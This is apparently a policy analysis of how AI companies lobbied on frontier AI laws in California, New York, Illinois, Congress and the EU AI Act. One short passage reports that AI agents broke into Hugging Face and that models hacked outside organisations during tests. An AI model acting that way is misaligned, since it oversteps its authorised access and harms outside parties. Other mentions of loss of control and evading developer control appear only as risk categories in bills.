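In May 2023 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to require licenses for the most powerful AI models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have placed binding safety duties on developers of such models, and in September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Over the same period Anthropic moved from supporting disclosure requirements to drafting a federal bill that would let a judge halt a model. If critics are right that companies determined the content of frontier laws, legislators' changes to their bills should match the directions the companies asked for.

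### Positions on the state bills

Company letters and public statements give the following positions.

| Bill | In favour | Against, or asking for changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic, with reservations, after amendments (21 August 2024) | OpenAI (21 August 2024), Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz; the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress | Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
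| California SB 53 | Anthropic (8 September 2025); OpenAI and Meta welcomed it after the signing | OpenAI asked in August 2025 that compliance with federal or European arrangements should suffice; Andreessen Horowitz, TechNet and Chamber of Progress objected | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Anthropic and OpenAI, when the governor signed it | An Anthropic co-founder criticised its fines (June 2025); the AI Alliance, which includes Meta, campaigned against it | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 in return for amendments |
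| Illinois SB 315 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Leading the Future, a political fund with Andreessen Horowitz's founders among its donors, opposes differing state rules in general | Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | OpenAI (9 September 2026), after both had passed | OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the four bills it backed that day | Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026 |

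OpenAI and Anthropic have been the most active under their own names. Google and Microsoft took fewer public stands on the later bills, but both belong to TechNet, a trade association through which they can object without signing the objection themselves. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, has been the most consistent opponent. It objected even to the mild final version of SB 53, arguing that the state was regulating how companies develop AI and that this would favour the biggest ones.

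OpenAI's support for the two 2026 California bills came too late to affect the legislature's votes. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced it in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), when both bills were already on their way to the governor. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that Newsom signed both the same day.

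Neither law requires much of OpenAI directly. SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria for designating independent evaluators, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that it does not require developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of its four chosen bills, and NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had lobbied against some of them.

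### How SB 1047 changed before the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. As amended, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

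On 23 July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators offering to support the bill if they amended it, and they amended it on 15 August. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted some, but not all, of Anthropic's proposals.

| Provision | Before | After | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | The Attorney General could seek them even if no harm had followed | Only after harm, or when public safety was under imminent threat | Anthropic |
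| Supervising body | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division; a board within an existing agency | Anthropic |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it | Anthropic had proposed a test based on reasonable care |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties only | Start-up founders and investors |
| Adapting another developer's model | A test based on compute | The adapter also had to spend more than $10 million before becoming responsible | Open-source developers |

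The first change mattered most. The earlier text would have let the state fine a developer for skipping a required test even if the model turned out to be harmless, but the later text would not have.

No other American frontier bill has such clear evidence that a company affected its wording: a dated request, a matching amendment three weeks later, and an acknowledgement from the bill's author. This evidence covers two of the three parts of Carpenter's test for capture, the industry's action and the shift in policy. The third, the public interest, is open to argument. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might enforce the wrong ones, whereas liability for actual harm would give companies a reason to find the right ones. The obvious objection is that a fine imposed after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

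Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom in a letter of 21 August that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Meta's main objection was that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open-weight models.

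*OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that OpenAI also lobbied Newsom to veto the bill. Salvaggio notes that the bill's risk-management duties resembled the ones Altman had recommended to the Senate. He allows for a sympathetic explanation, that OpenAI shared the bill's aims but objected to the details or to a state acting alone.

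Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, without publicly accepting the company's main argument. In his veto message, he rejected the view that California had no role. He said a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Other opponents of the bill included Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. The veto is consistent with corrosive capture, but the effect of OpenAI's lobbying cannot be separated from that of the other pressure on him.

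### What the governor changed in the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

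Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it, using SB 53 as the model. The rewrite removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent, to $1 million and $3 million. It also changed the test for a large developer from more than $100 million spent on training compute to more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that had spent $150 million on training compute and earned $50 million a year would therefore have met the original test but not the new one.

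Other amendments made the law stricter. They lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 and created a new state oversight office.

Jack Clark of Anthropic complained in June 2025 that New York could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he thought put smaller companies at risk. The bill did not cover companies that had spent less than $100 million on compute, so few small companies were in danger, but the fines were still reduced. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and universities, paid for advertisements against the bill. Some of the amendments match these complaints, but the evidence of a link is weaker than in California, where Wiener credited Anthropic by name. Hochul may also have wanted two large states to have the same rules. Either way, by using SB 53 as a model, she brought into New York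 law concessions that California's legislators had made to their own opponents.

Anthropic and OpenAI both now say they supported the RAISE Act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass it, along with SB 53 and SB 315. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* lists the same three laws as frameworks for other states to follow.

### Lobbying and election money

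Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying expenses rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million on lobbying across all issues in 2024. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Companies must disclose which bills they lobbied on but not which side they took, so these totals measure lobbying effort rather than what the companies asked for.

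AI companies have asked lawmakers for different things. By March 2025, the leading companies' message had shifted from asking for regulation to promoting growth and beating China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). Two months later, Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal transparency standard instead, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. White House officials complained to one another about Anthropic's lobbying and its hiring of former Biden staff, including Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra.

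Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. The Leading the Future network began in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025, although its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million. The network includes a non-profit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

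The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want more oversight of AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The results below are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were undecided.

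| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its success rate of 85 per cent, compared with Public First's 59 per cent, is a poor guide to its influence. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites WIRED's finding that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost.

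Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. He lost his congressional primary in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him, so money alone does not explain his loss. The attack was at odds with OpenAI's endorsement of his law. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said he hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". The money came from Brockman and his wife, not from OpenAI, but many of the company's employees objected, and he dropped plans to give another $25 million.

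Neither network can be sure that its candidates will vote the way it wants. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. It also supported Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Its strategists say they want a national framework, and Obernolte's original text would have overridden some state laws, so supporting him was consistent with opposing Bores.

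*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) found that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general-election races as the industry became unpopular. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count, but they are still short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. Opponents of regulation therefore have an easier task than its supporters. They need only enough friendly senators to block a bill.

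### The turn of 2026

Both companies published federal proposals in June 2026. Amodei explained in his essay that Anthropic had asked only for transparency in earlier years because nobody could yet tell what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He now thought the dangers were evident, above all from Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown that AI could threaten the security of banks and infrastructure. He proposed mandatory outside testing in four areas:

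- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control;
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

The government would be able to block models with unacceptable risks, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

The framework Anthropic published with the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, provided their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws Anthropic had supported, but the financial tests would exclude small companies.

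OpenAI's blueprint was more cautious about government power. According to a summary quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards but would not "approve or block deployments". The other federal rules would resemble Illinois's SB 315 and replace state laws on the same risks.

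Then came a summer of accidents. OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that its models had hacked outside organisations during tests. On 9 September Lehane wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He asked Congress to require common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports before it adjourned. These duties would fall on a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and spare start-ups and most open-weight developers. (Critics close to the White House say such rules would protect the leaders' dominance, which is a claim about competition.)

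Lehane also changed OpenAI's approach to the states. In 2024 Kwon had told Wiener that AI regulation was a federal matter. Lehane instead encouraged states to pass similar laws that Congress could later adopt, which he called "reverse federalism". He wanted governments to agree on when AI development should slow or stop, but he did not ask for an agency with the power to stop it, and he still presented the June blueprint as the way to a federal law.

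Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. The news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), lists his three steps as evaluators placed inside the companies, coordination within the industry and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

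On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI made this further voluntary commitment twenty days after Lehane had called for more than voluntary ones. Signing did not break his word, because he had also said that the company would pursue industry standards alongside legislation, but opponents of a statute could now cite the accord.

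Amodei published a second part on 30 November, with five principles for legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* gives them as follows:

- risk assessments before training and internal use as well as before release;
- independent tests and audits, with power to block unacceptable models;
- evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to build its own successor;
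- power for regulators to stop training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

He also wrote, in passages thezvi quotes, that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic had meanwhile postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January.

These proposals did not end the suspicion of capture. In September, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), published in the left-leaning New Republic, warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On the right, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) said Amodei's ideas had received little enthusiasm outside his own company.

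### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Between the two essays, Anthropic's representatives showed members of Congress a draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, but its conditions for stopping a model were narrower than the framework's.

| | Anthropic's June proposals | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act |
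|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The government | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Size of the danger | "Unacceptable" risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Imminent risk, with the same figures |
| Sources of the danger | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, evading the developer's control | Those three, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and unsupervised acts equivalent to serious crimes |

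Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess each developer periodically. The developer could pay them, but the payment could not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of the listed kinds would have 72 hours to report it. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that no other federal department or officer could stop a model's development, deployment or internal use.

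Mother Jones correctly objects that the draft would not let the government act against a model that might kill only a few people. But the thresholds behind this limit did not originate with the draft. California's SB 53 uses them to define the risks that developers must assess and disclose, and the FRONTIER Act uses them as a condition for suspension. The important differences between the two federal bills are the draft's shorter list of dangers and its requirement that the government persuade a judge.

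Anthropic has its own reasons for wanting a judge involved. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. In his June essay, Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Judicial review would give every developer that protection, even if the government had good reason to stop them.

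The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so the two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong law. By the end of November Amodei wanted states to be largely free to adopt tougher rules.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, at first called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was much harsher after the November essay, complaining in remarks quoted by Common Dreams that Anthropic had used its influence to support exactly one federal bill, which did none of the things Amodei now recommended. He did not believe the company had written a weak bill by mistake.

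An early draft can be weaker than its sponsor would like because the sponsor wants Republican votes, and Republicans still controlled Congress in October. But a company that writes its own draft and opens with a compromise has chosen where the bargaining starts. The draft is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic was ready to accept in law than the essays that came before and after it.

### Which bills fit which explanation

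Defenders of frontier laws say companies cannot have wanted laws they fought. Critics reply that the companies fought strict versions and then supported mild ones, so that the mild version became the accepted form of regulation.

The response to SB 1047 supports the defenders, at least for OpenAI, Google and Meta. All three could afford to comply, and the bill exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, yet they opposed it. OpenAI did so after the August amendments had weakened it. A company looking for any frontier law to use against its rivals would have had a reason to accept this one. Anthropic fits neither account well, because it bargained for a weaker bill and then gave it qualified support while the larger companies were still trying to defeat it.

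The critics' account fits the RAISE Act best. The legislature passed a ban on releasing dangerous models, the governor's amendments removed the ban, and OpenAI and Anthropic praised the result. SB 53 followed a similar course. OpenAI welcomed it only after the legislature had dropped its audit requirement and the governor had signed it. Anthropic endorsed it five days before final passage, when its support could still help but most of the concessions were already in the text.

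Illinois's SB 315 restored the independent audits that California had removed, and both companies still supported it, which is difficult for the critics to explain. If the companies had wanted only the mildest law available, they could have asked Illinois to copy California's. They may have changed their minds about audits as their models became more dangerous, which is Lehane's explanation for his endorsements in September. They may also have accepted audits hoping that Congress would adopt the Illinois version instead of something tougher. Their public statements are consistent with both motives.

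Of all the provisions in these bills, companies most successfully resisted a legal ban on releasing a dangerous model. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act each contained one, but none of the three enacted state laws does. OpenAI rejects a federal power to block models in its blueprint, while Anthropic accepts one in principle but limited it tightly in the bill it drafted. The content claim is strongest on this point, although Newsom and Hochul made the final decisions in their states.

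To find out what Anthropic wants now, Bullock has suggested that somebody draft the strong federal bill Amodei's November essay describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. OpenAI could be asked the same question, since it expects to back legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" but did not name a federal bill in its September statement. Both companies may face that question over the reworked FRONTIER Act in the new Congress.

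## What did companies seek and get in the EU's AI Act?

Several of the companies that now ask Congress for frontier rules spent 2022 and 2023 trying to limit the EU AI Act's requirements for models. At first, Google and Microsoft argued that the law should regulate only the uses of AI, as the European Commission's original draft had done. The Act is therefore a useful test of the claim that companies decide what such laws contain. If they do, the Act should have either no rules for models or only those the companies came to prefer once some rules looked inevitable.

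### Developers or deployers

The Commission's April 2021 draft required an assessment before sale only for high-risk uses, so a model with no fixed purpose did not fit the scheme. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes minutes in which the Commission said it had seen no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". Schyns wrote for Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. The group's freedom of information requests produced much of the public evidence about lobbying on the Act.

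In the first half of 2022, France chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, and proposed that developers of general-purpose systems assess their own products under lighter rules than those for high-risk systems. Google complained to the Commission that this "completely shifts the burden" to developers and that they would find some of the requirements difficult or impossible to meet. Microsoft wrote that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. Both companies wanted the duties to fall on deployers, the businesses that use a model for a particular purpose.

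Suppose a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on Google's model. The companies argued that the bank should answer for any discrimination, because only the bank knows what the tool is for. But the bank cannot inspect the model's training data, so it would be responsible for faults it could neither find nor fix. For this reason, an association of small European technology firms advised its members not to sign an industry letter against the French proposal. The US government took the companies' side in September 2022, and in December the Council postponed the question for at least 18 months.

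### OpenAI's white paper

OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft in September 2022. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published it in TIME the following June, a month after Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for licences. The paper made four main requests:

- GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2 should not count as high-risk by default;
- officials should drop an amendment that would make a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for a person's work;
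- developers should be able to make safety updates without waiting for a new assessment;
- drafting job descriptions, or exam questions for a person to check, should not count as a high-risk use.

Perrigo compared these requests with the version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, which was still a negotiating position. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 also meets most of the requests. It does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. It requires labels on convincing imitations, as OpenAI had suggested, and exempts many systems that only prepare work for a human decision. OpenAI got less of what it wanted on updates, because a developer must have a high-risk system reassessed after any substantial modification that the original assessment did not foresee.

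Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil liberties network, told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for". She was right about the text, but OpenAI's influence on it is harder to judge. Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same, and Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, objected that a high-risk label for systems like ChatGPT would cover many harmless activities. OpenAI told TIME that officials had invited its comments and that it had supported a separate category for foundation models, with fewer duties than high-risk systems.

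The paper does not flatly contradict Altman's testimony, because he wanted licences for models more capable than those then on sale, whereas the European rules would have covered products that OpenAI was already selling. Altman said in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat.

### The fight over foundation models

Parliament's June 2023 text would have required all developers of foundation models, whatever the model's size, to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then began closed negotiations on a final text. By October they were discussing an additional top tier for "very capable" models, which would undergo regular outside vetting.

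Microsoft and Google responded differently to the proposed top tier of rules for the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) quotes a Microsoft paper of 13 October in which the company asked for rules "focusing only on the most capable category of models". Days later, Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier. Microsoft explicitly requested frontier-focused regulation, but the negotiators were already considering the tier by then, and the change Microsoft wanted was to drop the rules for everyone else.

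In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to remove all binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reports that developers would publish data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the three governments' position to pressure from their domestic AI companies.

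France had reversed its 2022 position. In the meantime, former Google and Meta researchers had founded Mistral AI in Paris and raised €105 million within weeks. Their adviser and main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. While in office, he had said Europe needed more AI regulation. As an adviser to Mistral, he wrote that the proposed rules would effectively prohibit European language models, and he helped organise a protest letter from 150 companies.

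Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Mistral also had direct access to President Emmanuel Macron. Its representatives dined with him alongside Stanislas Polu, founder of another French start-up, Dust. Polu wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state act on it the next. The group adds that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues, but it cites no finding that he broke this restriction. French senators criticised his conflict of interest, and he reportedly gained €23 million on his Mistral shares.

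In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its lobbying papers argued that the law should regulate applications of AI and not the models themselves, and the German government adopted this argument. The French and German governments also wanted European companies that could compete with American ones, so their ministers may not have needed much persuading. But France had proposed duties for developers before it had a prominent developer to protect, and opposed them once it had one. This reversal makes Mistral's influence more plausible than it would be if the only evidence were that the final text matched Mistral's wishes.

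The three governments did not get their way. In December, negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models, in two tiers. All developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also give documentation to regulators and to businesses that build on their models. Only developers of models with systemic risk have the heavier duties, such as evaluating risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

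### Requests and results

The table compares requests in the published lobbying papers with the Act as adopted.

| Request | Who made it | Did the Act meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models should not be high-risk by default | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Yes |
| Duties only for deployers | Google and Microsoft in 2022; Aleph Alpha | No |
| Rules only for the most capable models | Microsoft in October 2023 | Partly: the heavier duties are limited to them |
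| No compulsory review by independent experts | Microsoft | Yes |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Partly: a public summary is enough |
| Transparency rules only for images, audio and video | Microsoft; Google wanted only deepfakes covered | No: chatbots must identify themselves and developers must mark generated text |
| No reporting of environmental impact | Google, Meta | Mostly: developers record energy use for regulators |

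The largest developers first argued that the Act should not put duties on them, but it does. They had much more success in keeping those duties light.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha gained most from the two tiers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold at the time. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, so a developer could build a serious competitor and still have only the light duties. The Act also exempts most open-weight developers below the threshold from the documentation requirements. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder was also satisfied.

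OpenAI and Google escaped the high-risk regime but had heavier duties than their smaller rivals. This is the reverse of Stigler's theory, in which incumbents use regulation to burden newcomers. In Europe the newcomers lobbied successfully for lighter rules. Corporate Europe Observatory suspects that the American companies were behind the newcomers, because Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in February 2024. Several people involved in the negotiations noticed that Microsoft and Google had lobbied less towards the end. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to investigate. The timing alone does not show that the deal was already under discussion in 2023.

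After the deal, companies still cared where the compute threshold was set. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to raise it and to widen the open-source exemption. The Act kept the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

People who wanted protection from ordinary models lost the most in the compromise. Parliament's text had required every developer of a foundation model to address risks to fundamental rights. Under the compromise, the developer of a smaller model has no such duty, even if thousands of employers use the model to sort job applications. The employers and the makers of the sorting software would instead have duties under the high-risk rules.

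### How far to trust the lobbying evidence

Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry had far more access than anyone else. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Members of the European Parliament recorded 277 meetings by mid-October, about two-thirds of them with industry, up from 56 per cent in the preceding years.

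The counts have weaknesses, several of which the group acknowledges. Reporting meetings is voluntary for most members of Parliament, and their assistants do not report them at all. Governments in the Council, where Mistral and Aleph Alpha had their greatest success, disclose very little. The counts also give a courtesy visit the same weight as a session on the wording of an article. The group later put industry's share of the Commission's 2023 meetings at 78 per cent, but its earlier numbers work out to 87 per cent.

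As a campaigning organisation, Corporate Europe Observatory also tends to announce the companies' victory early. Its report *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (February 2023) concluded that the lobbying had succeeded, because Parliament and the Council had both postponed the question of general-purpose AI. Parliament voted for rules on foundation models four months later. In November the group described the Act as having "no teeth left", a few weeks before negotiators agreed on binding duties for model developers. The documents it obtained are strong evidence of what companies asked for, but its claims about why officials agreed are weaker, because it seldom considers whether they found an argument persuasive on its merits.

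### The Code of Practice

The Act only outlines the duties for general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice fills in the details. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must prove compliance in some other way. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code from September 2024.

More than 1,000 people and organisations expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission's AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, found that model developers also had their own workshops with the experts in charge. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. The other organisations attended large online meetings where they submitted questions in advance and could not speak without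 permission. They got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

Google, however, complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. But the developers' advantage seems to have grown towards the end. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) said that the Commission had shown the latest text only to a few leading American companies. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, a non-profit that favours strong rules for these models.

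The third draft, of March 2025, weakened several measures.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk "for potential consideration" |
| Data sets obtained from others | Check that they respect copyright | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information |
| Uses of the model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

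Google and Microsoft had asked for the change on discrimination in identical words, which is strong evidence that they coordinated. The next draft included the change. They also had a legal argument, since the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and a small model can discriminate too. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the drafters could have decided either way.

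The change focused the frontier tier even more narrowly on catastrophic risks. The final Code, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers in this tier must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion over those. The final Code is stricter than the Act on outside review, since it expects independent evaluators to test the riskiest models, with some exceptions.

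Companies resisted the copyright measures most. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's opposition to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its opposition on copyright. The final Code nevertheless includes five copyright measures, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). One commits developers who collect data from the web to respect website owners' refusals.

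Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to sign the code of practice by 30 July 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final text came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first version had, though it still feared that the rules would slow AI development. Meta refused to sign, as it had threatened to do in February, months before the text was final.

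The Commission lists xAI as a signatory of only the safety and security chapter, which was written for frontier models. xAI did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, which apply to general-purpose models of every size, so it must show in another way that it meets those duties. Together with the dispute over copyright, this suggests that some developers found the safety duties easier to accept than rules about their training data. Lawsuits over that data were already under way, and any disclosure might have helped the plaintiffs.

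Developers could bargain with their signatures on the Code because the Commission wanted the largest companies to join. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission not to give in. They pointed out that it could make the Code generally valid without the companies' consent, and that a company that refused to sign would still have to obey the Act.

### What the Omnibus delayed

In the summer of 2025, companies asked for a pause in the Act itself. Dozens of European start-ups published an open letter demanding one, and BeBeez reports that members of a coalition of 60 European companies followed days later. The signatories included Mistral's founders and large industrial firms such as Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) had reported in April that the US government objected to the Code in a letter to the Commission. In July, IAPP's *European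 Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* noted that the Commission was still refusing any delay.

By November 2025, the European Commission had changed its mind about some of the rules and proposed a Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
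| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties, including by fines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

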